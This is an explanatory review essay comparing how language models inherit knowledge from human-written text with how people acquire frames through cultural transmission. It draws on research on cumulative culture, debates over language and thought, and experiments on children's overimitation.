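# How much of a language model's knowledge is inherited from human text, compared with how people learn frames from their culture

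## Frames, cultural learning and how a language model is trained

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, most of it written by people. People also learn much of what they know from others, through speech, example and writing. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, compares the two kinds of learning in terms of frames, the clusters of concepts, beliefs and habits with which a person interprets a situation. He claims that people acquire almost all their frames by watching others or absorbing existing knowledge, except for those that form in early infancy. He adds that developers train the leading neural networks in a fairly similar way, on large collections of data that humans or other networks have generated.

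Ngo wrote this in 2023 and published it later, noting that he still broadly stood by the ideas but not necessarily by every claim. In his newer work he tries to be more precise and seldom uses the word "frame". The remark about neural networks is one sentence in an essay on how people should reason, so it is best read as a hypothesis.

The claim about people is better supported, though Ngo qualifies it. Learning is not wholly passive, because learners have to seek knowledge out and judge whether its source deserves trust. The claim also concerns how people acquire frames and leaves open where the frames came from. Somebody had to construct each of them, and Ngo thinks that sharpening a frame usually takes active work such as running experiments or solving puzzles. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* also cautions that learning is rarely purely social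 or purely individual and mostly mixes trial and error with input from others.

### What a frame is

*Meta-rationality and frames* (Ngo, 2023) gives a deliberately rough definition of a frame as a cluster of mental entities (such as concepts, beliefs, heuristics, skills, habits and values) that tend to be active together. Clusters can be more or less frame-like, and frames sit inside larger frames. For example, the concept of voltage comes to mind along with current and resistance. These concepts are part of a larger frame that includes knowledge of how to design circuits, which is itself part of a frame that includes a general conviction that the world works mechanically and that science can explain it.

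Two people can share a concept and still place it in different frames. "Electricity" means different things to a quantum physicist and an electrical engineer, and there may be few specific claims about it that matter to both. A builder and an economist looking at the same house both have the concepts of door and window, but they notice different features and give them different weight. Ngo compares switching frames to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, where the lines that form the duck's bill can also be seen as the rabbit's ears.

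Frames in this sense also carry values. Ngo's examples include environmentalism, Darwinism, patriotism and the rule of thumb "move as fast as possible". Ngo concedes that the definition is vague. The researcher Jan Kulveit suggested equating frames with the layered predictive models that some neuroscientists use to explain perception, but Ngo was reluctant, doubting that the formal version would keep the practical intuitions. The vagueness makes inheritance harder to measure, because there is no agreed way to count frames.

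The word "frame" has older technical uses that are easy to confuse with Ngo's. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, the computer scientist Minsky (1974) used it to mean a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots to fill and default values for whatever the observer has not yet checked. Minsky placed the idea in the tradition of the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's "schema" and the historian Thomas Kuhn's "paradigm", so it is related to Ngo's. But his account of where new frames come from focuses more on the individual. When no stored frame fits, the thinker adapts the best one available and remembers the result.

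In linguistics, Charles Fillmore's frame semantics ties the meaning of words to such structures. Petruck's *Frame semantics* defines a frame as a system of concepts so connected that understanding any one of them requires understanding the whole system. For example, "buy", "sell", "pay" and "cost" all depend on one scene with a buyer, a seller, goods and money.

The framing effect in psychology is a separate idea, concerning the wording of a choice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With the outcomes worded as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option. Preferences reversed when the same outcomes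 were worded differently.

### Cultural transmission and cumulative culture

Cultural transmission is the passing of knowledge, skills and values from person to person by teaching, imitation, speech or writing. The ecologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*, define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire socially from other members of their species. A language model does not meet that definition, if only because it is not human, though theorists disagree about whether it counts as a cultural learner in some wider sense.

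Cumulative culture is a stronger phenomenon, in which people keep an improvement, the next generation adds to it, and the result eventually exceeds what any one person could invent. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues proposed that this accumulation sets human culture apart, and they called the mechanism the "ratchet effect". *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* explains that people keep superior modifications and drop inferior ones, so the skill rarely deteriorates.

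Some researchers use the term less strictly. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the competing definitions and identified a set of core criteria that other species may also meet. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* lists these criteria as a change in behaviour, its transfer by social learning, an improvement in performance, and repetition of the cycle. Researchers have so far observed further features, such as recombining elements from separate traditions, only in humans.

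Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that cultural learning matters more than intelligence to what people can do. They disagree with a view they attribute to John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, that humans spread across the globe because they can improvise and reason about cause and effect, and that social learning mainly serves to share the effort of discovery. Their best-known counterexample is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set out in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years, and became trapped in the ice at King William Island. Every man died, although the Netsilik had lived there for almost a thousand years and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, and his crew survived because he learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing,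 hunt seals and manage dogs.

Lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men, which makes their story hard to interpret. The history of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is better evidence, because the same group lost knowledge and later regained it in the same place. An epidemic in the 1820s killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered that these tools existed but could not work out how to make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, grew.

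Copying alone does not build up such a stock of knowledge. In the evolutionary models that Boyd and colleagues describe, copiers avoid the effort of finding things out, so while they are rare they do better than people who learn for themselves. As copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers. Their information has passed through more people since someone observed the world, so it is more likely to be out of date. Copying spreads until the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of the saved effort. The population then does no better on average than one in which nobody copies.

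Culture makes a whole population better adapted, then, only if people do more than copy. They may trust their own observation when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not, or compare several teachers and follow the most successful. They may also start from an inherited design and alter it a little. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, in imitation of a European ship's rudder, hoping to keep the boat steady enough to fire a gun. It worked poorly, but younger hunters made cruder versions, hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and found that the hidden ones worked. Small changes over the next fifty years produced the modern keel.

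A practice can work this way even if the people who follow it cannot say why. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied food taboos in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some large species there carry ciguatera, a toxin that accumulates up the food chain and can harm a foetus or pass into breast milk. More than 87 percent of the women said they avoid moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle during pregnancy. Based on interviews with 75 women about 269 pregnancies, the rate of fish poisoning was 0.070 cases a year when a woman was neither pregnant nor breastfeeding. It was roughly 30 percent lower in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy (0.048) and 60 percent lower during breastfeeding (0.027). The researchers looked at the last 28 weeks separately because many women cannot stand the smell of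 any fish in the first trimester, which would lower the rate with or without a taboo.

The figures rely on memory, and so few women ignore the taboos that Henrich and Henrich could not compare them with the women who follow them. Still, the foods that nearly everyone avoids are the toxic ones, and the women did not identify them by reasoning about toxins. According to Boyd and colleagues, the women share the taboos but explain them in quite different ways, and exchange little information beyond the taboos themselves. They learn the taboos from family and from respected older women. Some also avoid octopus or freshwater eel, for which the study finds no such benefit. People who adopt what others do without knowing why pick up harmless errors along with the protective taboos, and Boyd and colleagues expect them to pick up harmful errors too if these are common and not patently false.

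Bitter manioc shows why a learner might do well to follow a custom without reasoning too much about it. The root contains cyanide, and people make it edible by long leaching and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* cites Henrich's point that amounts too small to taste still do serious damage over the years. A clever cook who stopped the process as soon as the bitterness was gone would therefore not notice that the food was still harmful.

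### How a language model is trained

Developers first divide text into tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Take the sentence "Antibiotics do not cure colds", and for simplicity treat each word as one token. Given the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible fifth. Suppose "colds" gets 2 percent. The training program scores the prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

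penalty = −log₂(0.02) ≈ 5.6 bits

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 25 percent, the penalty would be 2 bits. The training program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. It does this across the whole corpus, usually trillions of tokens. This first and longest stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer requests.

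Training does not check the sentence "antibiotics do not cure colds" against what happens to patients. If the opposite claim had been more common in the corpus, the same procedure would have made that claim more probable. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for knowledge that comes from what others report rather than from what the learner observes or works out. But a model must do more than store testimony to predict it well. It gives "colds" a higher probability if its parameters somehow reflect that the next word should be a noun, that the subject is illness, and that the illness must be one that bacteria do not cause.

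Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on example answers, or collect ratings of competing answers and adjust the model towards the kind that raters prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. The source of the reward affects how much the model inherits from people. It inherits human preferences from a human rater, but much less from a program that runs its code and checks whether it works, although a person probably chose the task and wrote the test.

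Synthetic data is training text written by a model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or stronger. When a small model is trained on worked solutions from a large one, the solutions are synthetic data and the training is distillation. In an older and narrower form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible output, including the less likely ones. Both practices make it harder to trace which knowledge came from human text. A student can learn a fact that is missing from the human-written text in its own training data but that the teacher learned from a person's writing.

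### What a model can inherit, and three ways to ask how much

"Knowledge" covers several things that a learner can inherit separately. The simplest is a fact, or a supposed fact, such as that viruses cause colds. A concept is a category that the learner can apply to new statements, so someone who has the concept of a virus can understand a sentence about a virus discovered yesterday. A frame determines which concepts to apply and when. David Chapman, a writer Ngo draws on, illustrates the difference with a conversation about a refrigerator. One person asks whether there is any water in it, and the other says yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true and uses the chemical concept of water correctly, but it applies the wrong frame, since the first speaker presumably wanted a drink.

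A direct question will usually show whether a model has a fact, an unfamiliar case will show whether it can use a concept, and what it brings up unprompted will show its frame. For example, if a user asks for a description of a house and gives no purpose, the answer might dwell on the roof beams or on the price, depending on the frame. Ngo also holds that people build frames gradually out of simpler concepts and skills, so that knowing more history makes it easier to grasp a frame for modern society. A learner could therefore inherit every component from others and still put some of them together itself, which makes the inherited share of a frame harder to state than that of a list of facts.

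"How much" is also ambiguous, and researchers can measure it in at least three ways. The most literal is retention, which is how much of the training text remains in the model, either as passages it can reproduce word for word or as bits of information about the corpus held in its parameters. Retention can understate how much the model inherited. A doctor who cannot recite a line of any textbook, for example, may still have learned most of medicine from textbooks.

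Tracing means starting with a particular answer and looking for the training documents that did most to make it probable. It works best for rare facts. When a hundred thousand pages state the same fact, each contributes almost nothing, so every page can get a low score even if the answer depends entirely on those pages as a group.

Removal best matches what people ordinarily mean by the question. Developers leave out some text, retrain the model, and see what it can no longer do, much as the epidemic accidentally removed knowledge from the Polar Inuit. The method is expensive, and traces of the missing knowledge tend to survive in other documents, but it can distinguish between the knowledge a model must be given and the knowledge it can recover on its own.

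The three measures can give different results for the same answer. A model that correctly gives 17 × 24 as 408 may have retained no sentence containing that product, and tracing might lead to pages that explain long multiplication in general. In that case, removing every page that mentions 17 × 24 would probably not change the answer, while removing all arithmetic might leave the model unable to multiply. A model's ability to give an obscure bishop's birth date depends on the one or two pages that record it, because no general method can recover the date without them.

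## Theoretical arguments for and against the parallel

A model could inherit nearly all its knowledge from people and still learn differently from any person. Theorists who compare the two disagree about both models and people. The psychologist Gary Lupyan and two colleagues think the parallel is close, because both kinds of learner get many of their concepts from words that earlier generations shaped. Others regard a model as a medium, like print, or think it copies the results of human learning without having the ability that produced them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton rejects the parallel because he doubts that people learn mainly by imitation.

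### Words as inherited abstractions

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a vocabulary is a stock of thousands of abstractions that many people developed over time, rather than a set of labels for categories that already exist in nature. They also argue that these abstractions are far easier to learn than to invent. Their main example is number. Hardly anybody could invent words for exact quantities, but children readily learn them along with the rest of their language. People who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live among others who count.

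Lupyan and colleagues' other premise is that a program that has to predict many kinds of text well ends up representing whatever produced the text. Counting pairs of words is enough to learn that "morning" often follows "Good", but not to predict recipes, descriptions of feelings and reports of scientific findings. They conclude that any sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language, whether biological or artificial, acquires a compressed model of the world as people see it. Such a learner would pick up many of the parts from which people build frames just by learning to use words. The claim doesn't extend to how efficiently the two learn, since models need orders of magnitude more language than any person hears, and Lupyan and colleagues warn against drawing the analogy too strictly.

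Since the conclusion also covers people, it needs evidence that language changes human thought rather than only expressing it. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Adults who lose language after a stroke can find it hard to attend to a single feature of an object, for example to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. In experiments that keep everything else the same, people learn a category more easily if it has a name. They also find rules harder to learn when a second task interferes with their use of language.

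Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that language mainly transmits thoughts that other parts of the brain produce. They describe a network of areas in the left hemisphere that responds to speech, writing and signing, and is sensitive to both grammar and word meanings. It does not respond to arithmetic or to reasoning about other minds, which engage other networks. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and understand what somebody else believes.

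A single such patient is enough to show that an adult can reason without language. These patients are weaker evidence against Lupyan's view, because they had learned language as children and used it for years before the damage. Fedorenko and colleagues restrict their conclusion to mature brains and describe the evidence on development as complex and controversial. They also note that a person can reduce nine objects to the digit "9" as easily as to the word "nine", and that mathematical reasoning does not engage the language areas. But children learn digits from other people too, so the concept is no less inherited when a digit replaces the word.

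Lupyan and colleagues reply that separate brain areas need not have separate origins. With practice, specialised circuits come to handle grammar and speech sounds, but language can still shape what the rest of the brain learns. Hearing a word, for example, can enable people to see an object they would otherwise miss, even though vision is not a linguistic process. Lupyan and colleagues argue the same about models, in which researchers have found specialised circuits for making verbs agree with nouns. A model probably diagnoses illness by quite different mechanisms, but it would be a mistake to infer that its diagnostic ability is independent of language.

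The evidence from aphasia is also less uniform than Fedorenko and colleagues suggest. Baldo and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, used a card-sorting test in which patients must infer the sorting rule from feedback. Seventy percent of the patients completed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with severely impaired comprehension did. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well. This pattern fits Lupyan's argument, which depends more on vocabulary than on grammar. However, an injury large enough to severely impair comprehension may also damage areas needed for reasoning, so the result does not show that losing words caused the failure.

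Fedorenko's more recent work narrows the disagreement. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, accept that people learn much of their factual knowledge through language, but doubt that the brain's language areas store it. These areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that they process sentences without comparing them with knowledge of the world. According to Casto and colleagues, the language areas build a shallow representation from the way people use words, and deep understanding requires passing it on to other areas, which model places, objects and minds.

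Casto and colleagues compare the shallow stage to early language models such as GPT-2 and say that researchers have not agreed on how much meaning the statistics of language can capture. Both sides therefore accept that people inherit a great deal through words. They disagree about whether a learner with only words can also develop the kind of world model that Casto and colleagues locate outside the brain's language areas.

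### Models as a means of transmission

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that a large model belongs in the same category as print and libraries, and that it is a mistake to compare it with a child as a learner. Writing, print, libraries and Internet search let people use what others have found out, but they cannot make discoveries. Discovery requires agents who perceive and act on the world, revise their beliefs as evidence accumulates, and set new goals. Farrell and colleagues maintain that large models lack these abilities and only summarise and rearrange what people have produced. On this account, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

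They describe such a summary as a "lossy" representation, meaning that it is incomplete, selective and impossible to invert. Their example, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is a price. If the price of copper doubles, a manufacturer can respond by using less copper without knowing whether a mine has flooded or a new industry has started to buy the metal. The price leaves out the cause, and nobody can work back to it, since either event could have produced the same price. Prices are also selective, because they may omit harm to outsiders, such as the harm from carbon emissions. A model is lossy in the same way. It may reproduce some passages word for word, but nobody could recover the whole training corpus from its parameters.

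A summary can leave out details that matter a great deal to some people. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives the example of the nineteenth-century Chicago grain market, where broad grades spared buyers from inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed good grain with poorer grain until the mixture only just qualified for a higher grade. The owners profited from quality differences that the grades ignored, at the farmers' expense.

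Language models lose accuracy mainly on rare cases, because training for good average performance sacrifices some accuracy in unusual situations for more accuracy in common ones. Models therefore do worse with small groups of people, thinly documented subjects and anything really new, and they may give no sign that a case is unfamiliar.

The comparison with a library is weakest where models generalise. A model can multiply two numbers whose product appears nowhere in its training text, which a library of arithmetic textbooks cannot do. Farrell and colleagues partly answer this objection by also comparing models to markets, which produce prices that no buyer or seller knew beforehand. Still, showing that models pass on human knowledge does not settle whether they also learn, since a schoolteacher does both.

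Reinforcement learning raises a bigger difficulty, because when the reward depends on whether a model's code works, part of what the model learns comes from running the code and not from any human author. In 2026, AI systems also produced proofs of open mathematical problems, which are hard to describe as summaries of existing text. Farrell and colleagues allow that an artificial system could in principle seek the truth as people do, but in March 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from human abilities.

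Farrell and Shalizi still use this classification in 2026. They argue that language models are summaries of their training text, which developers then process further so that the models converse more naturally and handle more complex tasks. This describes a base model well, but it fits less well once the further training includes trial and error, which can add knowledge that the original text did not contain.

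The position is most persuasive as a warning about relying on language models. Farrell and colleagues remark that imitation would be pointless without innovation, and the evolutionary models that Boyd and colleagues describe lead to the same conclusion. If language models only passed on and recombined what people had written, someone else would still have to discover anything new about the world.

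### Copying the results of human learning

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, grants that language models have some of the abilities of human minds, but doubts that they acquired them in a similar way. *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (Levine, 2025) considers an argument that they did. A simple theory that predicts a great deal is usually a good candidate for the truth, so if a simple training algorithm gives a computer many human abilities, perhaps people learn by a similar algorithm. But the computer learned from text that human minds had produced, so it may instead have copied how those minds work without sharing the process that formed them. Levine calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave know the world only from shadows on the wall. For a language model, the shadows are the text that people have put on the Internet.

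Levine's main evidence is video, which contains a great deal of information about how objects move and what people do. If predicting the next item were enough to learn how the world works, models that predict the next frame of a video should develop abilities like those of models that predict the next word. When Levine wrote in June 2025, they had not. He argues that this is because language models did not have to learn about the world from scratch. A writer has already picked out the objects, causes and intentions that matter, whereas a camera records patterns of light. A model that learns to predict the writing can copy these distinctions without working out how to make them from raw experience.

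The comparison with video is an imperfect test, though, because most of the detail in a video frame, such as leaves moving in the background, is irrelevant to the events shown, and a model may devote much of its capacity to it. A model that ignored such detail better might close the gap without changing the basic approach.

Researchers at Meta and New York University interpret the same allegory differently. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they take the objects behind the shadows to be things in the physical world, not minds. They studied how to train models from scratch on images and video as well as text. If this approach gave models what text-only models lack, the problem would be the data, and Levine would have less reason to think that people learn by a different process.

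A more basic objection is that people also adopt results without repeating the process that produced them. The women of Yasawa follow food taboos that none of them worked out, and children learn to count without reinventing arithmetic. Culture would be of little use if every generation had to repeat each discovery. Models and people therefore both copy the products of human learning.

To contrast people with models, Levine needs to show that people, besides inheriting knowledge, have a way of learning from the world that models lack. The Greenland hunters who developed the kayak keel learned this way by testing each change on the water. Levine's view implies that a model trained only on text inherits many designs but not the ability to improve them through such tests.

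### Imitation and experience

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that people learn mainly by trying things and seeing what happens. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), he bases this on what people share with other animals. Animals learn to predict events and to control them by trial and error, and ordinary life does not give them examples of the right action. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone to copy, and squirrels learn without school. Sutton sees people as animals with a thin layer of language on top. But language models learn from records of what a person said in a given situation. He argues that they can predict what somebody would say but not what will happen, and that they do not change in response to unexpected events. He concludes that the two kinds of learning are fundamentally different.

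Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system that only imitates people will inherit the errors of its time along with the knowledge, and become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects. With reasoning from 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, and with reasoning from 300 years ago, to Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world.

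In "Welcome to the Era of Experience," David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that AI should learn from the consequences of its own actions. Human feedback can still help if it reports a consequence. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, while an expert who has only read the recipe is guessing. Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using feedback from a formal proving system. This is good evidence that a learner can go well beyond the human examples it starts with, but not that it could have done so without them.

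Joseph Henrich's research, however, suggests that people also depend on inherited knowledge. Patel told Sutton that, in Henrich's view, seal hunting in the Arctic involves so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton agreed, but said imitation was still "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Sutton is mostly describing how learning works and Henrich what people learn. A toddler who tries to say "milk" has to find the right tongue movements by trial and error, since the parent's tongue is mostly out of sight, but the word itself comes from the parent. Sutton may be right that children and squirrels learn by much the same basic mechanism, while Henrich is right that most of what a child ends up knowing came from others.

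Henrich's point matters more for the inheritance of frames. Learning from personal experience can also fail, because trial and error can correct a mistake only if the consequences come soon enough for the learner to connect them with the cause. The harm from badly prepared manioc often appears too late for that. A community can sometimes detect a slow danger that no individual could, and later generations benefit by copying its practices. Silver and Sutton could fairly answer that the community's knowledge still came from contact with the world, but each person could still have acquired that knowledge by copying.

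Patel also disputes the sharp line between imitation and trial and error in machines. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast episode he describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. The mathematics partly bears him out. Suppose again that the next word in the text is "colds" and that the model gives it a probability p of 2 percent. If the model picked a token according to its own probabilities and earned one point for matching the text, its expected reward would be p. Pretraining raises the logarithm of p instead, and the two gradients (the directions in which the training program changes the parameters) are related as follows:

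∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p

On this example, both methods push the parameters in the same direction, but pretraining pushes 1/p = 50 times as hard. It also gives the right answer every time, whereas a model that had to guess would find it about once in fifty attempts. The difference that matters to Sutton remains, because the reward is for matching what a person wrote and the rest of the text stays the same whatever the model guesses. Training therefore provides no information about what the model's own words would have led to.

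Their practical disagreement is about whether human text is a good place to start. Patel thinks it gives a model reasonable first attempts, which trial and error can improve. He compares it to fossil fuel, which was worth using even though it will run out. Sutton answers that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but in practice always has been, because researchers become attached to it and are overtaken by methods that learn from experience. He now seems to think language models are more than a dead end. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia, he says they represent about a quarter of intelligence.

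Sutton also complains that a language model stops learning once its training ends. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects that a system can keep learning even if the model inside it stays fixed. For example, a program could save notes on failed attempts and give them to the model before the next one. The system could then build on experience, although the model would be reading about past attempts rather than updating its parameters.

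### What children have before language

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Sutton that language comes late, but gives a different account of what comes before it. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he argues that brains are built from the start to model a changing world, judge the likely effects of actions and choose between them. Mice can do this with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Children can do it before they talk, which is partly why they learn language so quickly. Language then lets them learn from other people, including earlier generations. Tenenbaum calls this route "growing up" and contrasts it with "scaling up", in which developers first train a system to predict patterns and hope that reasoning and an understanding of the world will emerge.

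Some of his evidence comes from people's judgments about piles of blocks. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick wrote a program that reconstructs a pictured scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments, much as a video game does. Without training on either task, it predicts quite accurately which towers people will judge to be stable, and it also predicts whether they will say that a bump to the table would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. In January 2025 Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reported that language models with vision could name the colours of such blocks but matched people's judgments of stability poorly.

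Tenenbaum and his colleagues then used a language model only to translate verbal descriptions of the blocks into code for a simulation, which produced the judgments. These matched people's answers almost as closely as the earlier program's judgments from pictures had. The result supports a division of labour between language and a separate model of the world. It does not show how a child comes to have such a model, because cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the simulation code, as Tenenbaum acknowledges. AI has also advanced a great deal since the tests by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues.

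He also sees models' uneven abilities as a sign that they do not develop as children do. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a very difficult American math contest for high-school students, but scored less than 75 percent on a math contest for third and fourth graders. A child would normally master the easier material first. This is evidence that models take a different path to competence, but it does not show that they cannot reach the later stages.

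Tenenbaum and Lupyan disagree less about infants than the titles of their papers suggest. Lupyan and colleagues accept that non-linguistic experience is enough for the kinds of intelligence found in other animals. Tenenbaum accepts that language greatly extends human thought and carries almost everything people know beyond their direct experience. In Tenenbaum's account, then, children inherit most of their knowledge much as a language model does, but they already have a working model of the world when they start learning from language, while a language model has to build one from text.

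### Where the predictions differ

A system that learned without human language would be the most direct test of Lupyan's view. Lupyan and colleagues predict that it could match other animals but would struggle with analogies, a sophisticated theory of mind, and the wide range of skills that people learn but don't need for survival. Sutton expects nearly the opposite, since he thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to human intelligence. David Silver, Sutton's co-author, has founded a company to build such a system. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the company's investors Huang and Lin, describes a planned "superlearner" that would have no pretraining and would discover all its knowledge through its own experience. If it developed human-like abstractions, that would be strong evidence against Lupyan's claim that language is a key ingredient.

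The reverse test is a learner that has language but lacks some other source of knowledge. If Lupyan is right, blind people and text-only models should both be able to learn a good deal about how things look from language alone. Casto and colleagues would expect that knowledge to remain shallow unless the learner can connect it to a model of objects and places. Levine and Lupyan both expect a machine to learn more from text than from the same effort spent on video, so comparing text with video cannot decide between them. They disagree about people, because Lupyan and colleagues expect a person deprived of language to lack some important concepts, while Levine thinks people have a way to form concepts from experience.

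Farrell and colleagues predict that a model's accuracy will fall as a subject becomes rarer in its training text, and that models will be better at passing on known solutions than at finding new ones. Gopnik's group has tested the second prediction by asking children and models to choose substitutes for missing tools. Lupyan and colleagues are more hopeful about novelty because they think a learner that has acquired many concepts can recombine them. Silver and Sutton are also pessimistic about imitation, but expect the limit to disappear once a system can act and learn from the results.

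Researchers can also test Silver and Sutton's example of an AI from an earlier age by training a model only on text written before a chosen date. If Silver and Sutton are right, the model should reason in the frames of that period and be unable to move beyond them without new observations. If it reached a later discovery by combining older ideas, that would support Lupyan, provided the training data contained no later text. Human-like mistakes in an ordinary model would be much weaker evidence, because all of these theorists would expect a learner trained on human text to make some of them.

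## Experiments on whom and what people copy, with matching tests on models

Psychologists have studied copying mostly in young children, who copy more faithfully than a task requires but are choosy about whom they believe. Later experiments on adults followed a design through several generations of learners. Some tests on language models are similar enough to compare with this work, especially those that check whether a learner comes to rely more on a source that has been right before.

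### Copying steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared 12 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 children aged 3 and 4 at nurseries in Scotland. A demonstrator poked a tool into a hole in the top of a box, where a barrier blocked it, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward. Only the actions at the front were necessary. One box was opaque. The other was identical but clear, so anybody watching could see that the top hole led nowhere. Horner and Whiten counted how many of the tool insertions went into the useless hole:

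| Group | Opaque box (median) | Clear box (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step, then mostly dropped it once they could see what it did. Those that started with the clear box ignored the step and kept ignoring it when the box was opaque. The children copied it in every condition. They probably knew enough to skip it, since other studies have found that children of this age can predict which changes to an apparatus will matter.

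The children may have wanted to please the demonstrator, and this is harder to rule out. In a pilot study, children said they thought the game was about copying, so in the main experiment the demonstrator left the room and a hidden camera recorded what the children did. But the children had seen the demonstration three times before their first attempt, which may have convinced them that every step was deliberate.

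Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour and tried hard to stop it. They first trained 63 children aged 3 to 5 to spot useless actions. For example, an adult would tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and the children were praised for saying that the feather was silly. The adult then opened unfamiliar, largely transparent objects using both useful and useless actions, and left each child alone to get out the toy inside.

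The children copied the useless actions far more often than 62 other children who had the same training but never saw the adult open the objects. The odds of performing the useless action were 147 times as high on one object, 22 times on another and 5 times on a third. Children who had done best in the training copied just as much as the rest. With a new group, the adult warned that one of the actions might be silly and told the children to do only what was necessary, but this made no significant difference.

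Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically assume that an adult's deliberate actions are part of how an unfamiliar object works. To test this against the rival explanation that children have a general urge to copy, they used an object in two halves, with the useful action on one half and the useless action on the other. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied both actions. Without the connector, children performed the useless action no more often than those who had seen no demonstration. Presumably they could not believe that acting on one object would open another that it did not touch. This result comes from only 29 children, so it is weaker evidence than the main finding.

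*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports results that do not fit this explanation. The tasks used familiar objects, which left little to misunderstand, but 62 percent of the children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and older children did so more often. Children who copied an action later rated it more irrational than children who had not copied it, so they seem to have known it was pointless. Both explanations may be right, since a child has more reason to trust an adult's way of opening an unfamiliar object than a familiar one.

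Over-imitation is well established. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* notes that researchers have found it in adults and in several cultures, but not in other primates. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high levels of it even among children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. It also discusses the idea that people copy everything at first and drop what they don't need once they have some experience.

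It is less clear how common overimitation is outside the laboratory. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, point out that most experiments use a puzzle box with a reward inside, and the demonstrator is usually a stranger. Scoring often ignores the order of the actions and whether a child taps the box once or five times, although order and number can be essential in a prayer or ritual. Few experiments have used tasks with no visible result, though such tasks are common in cultural practice.

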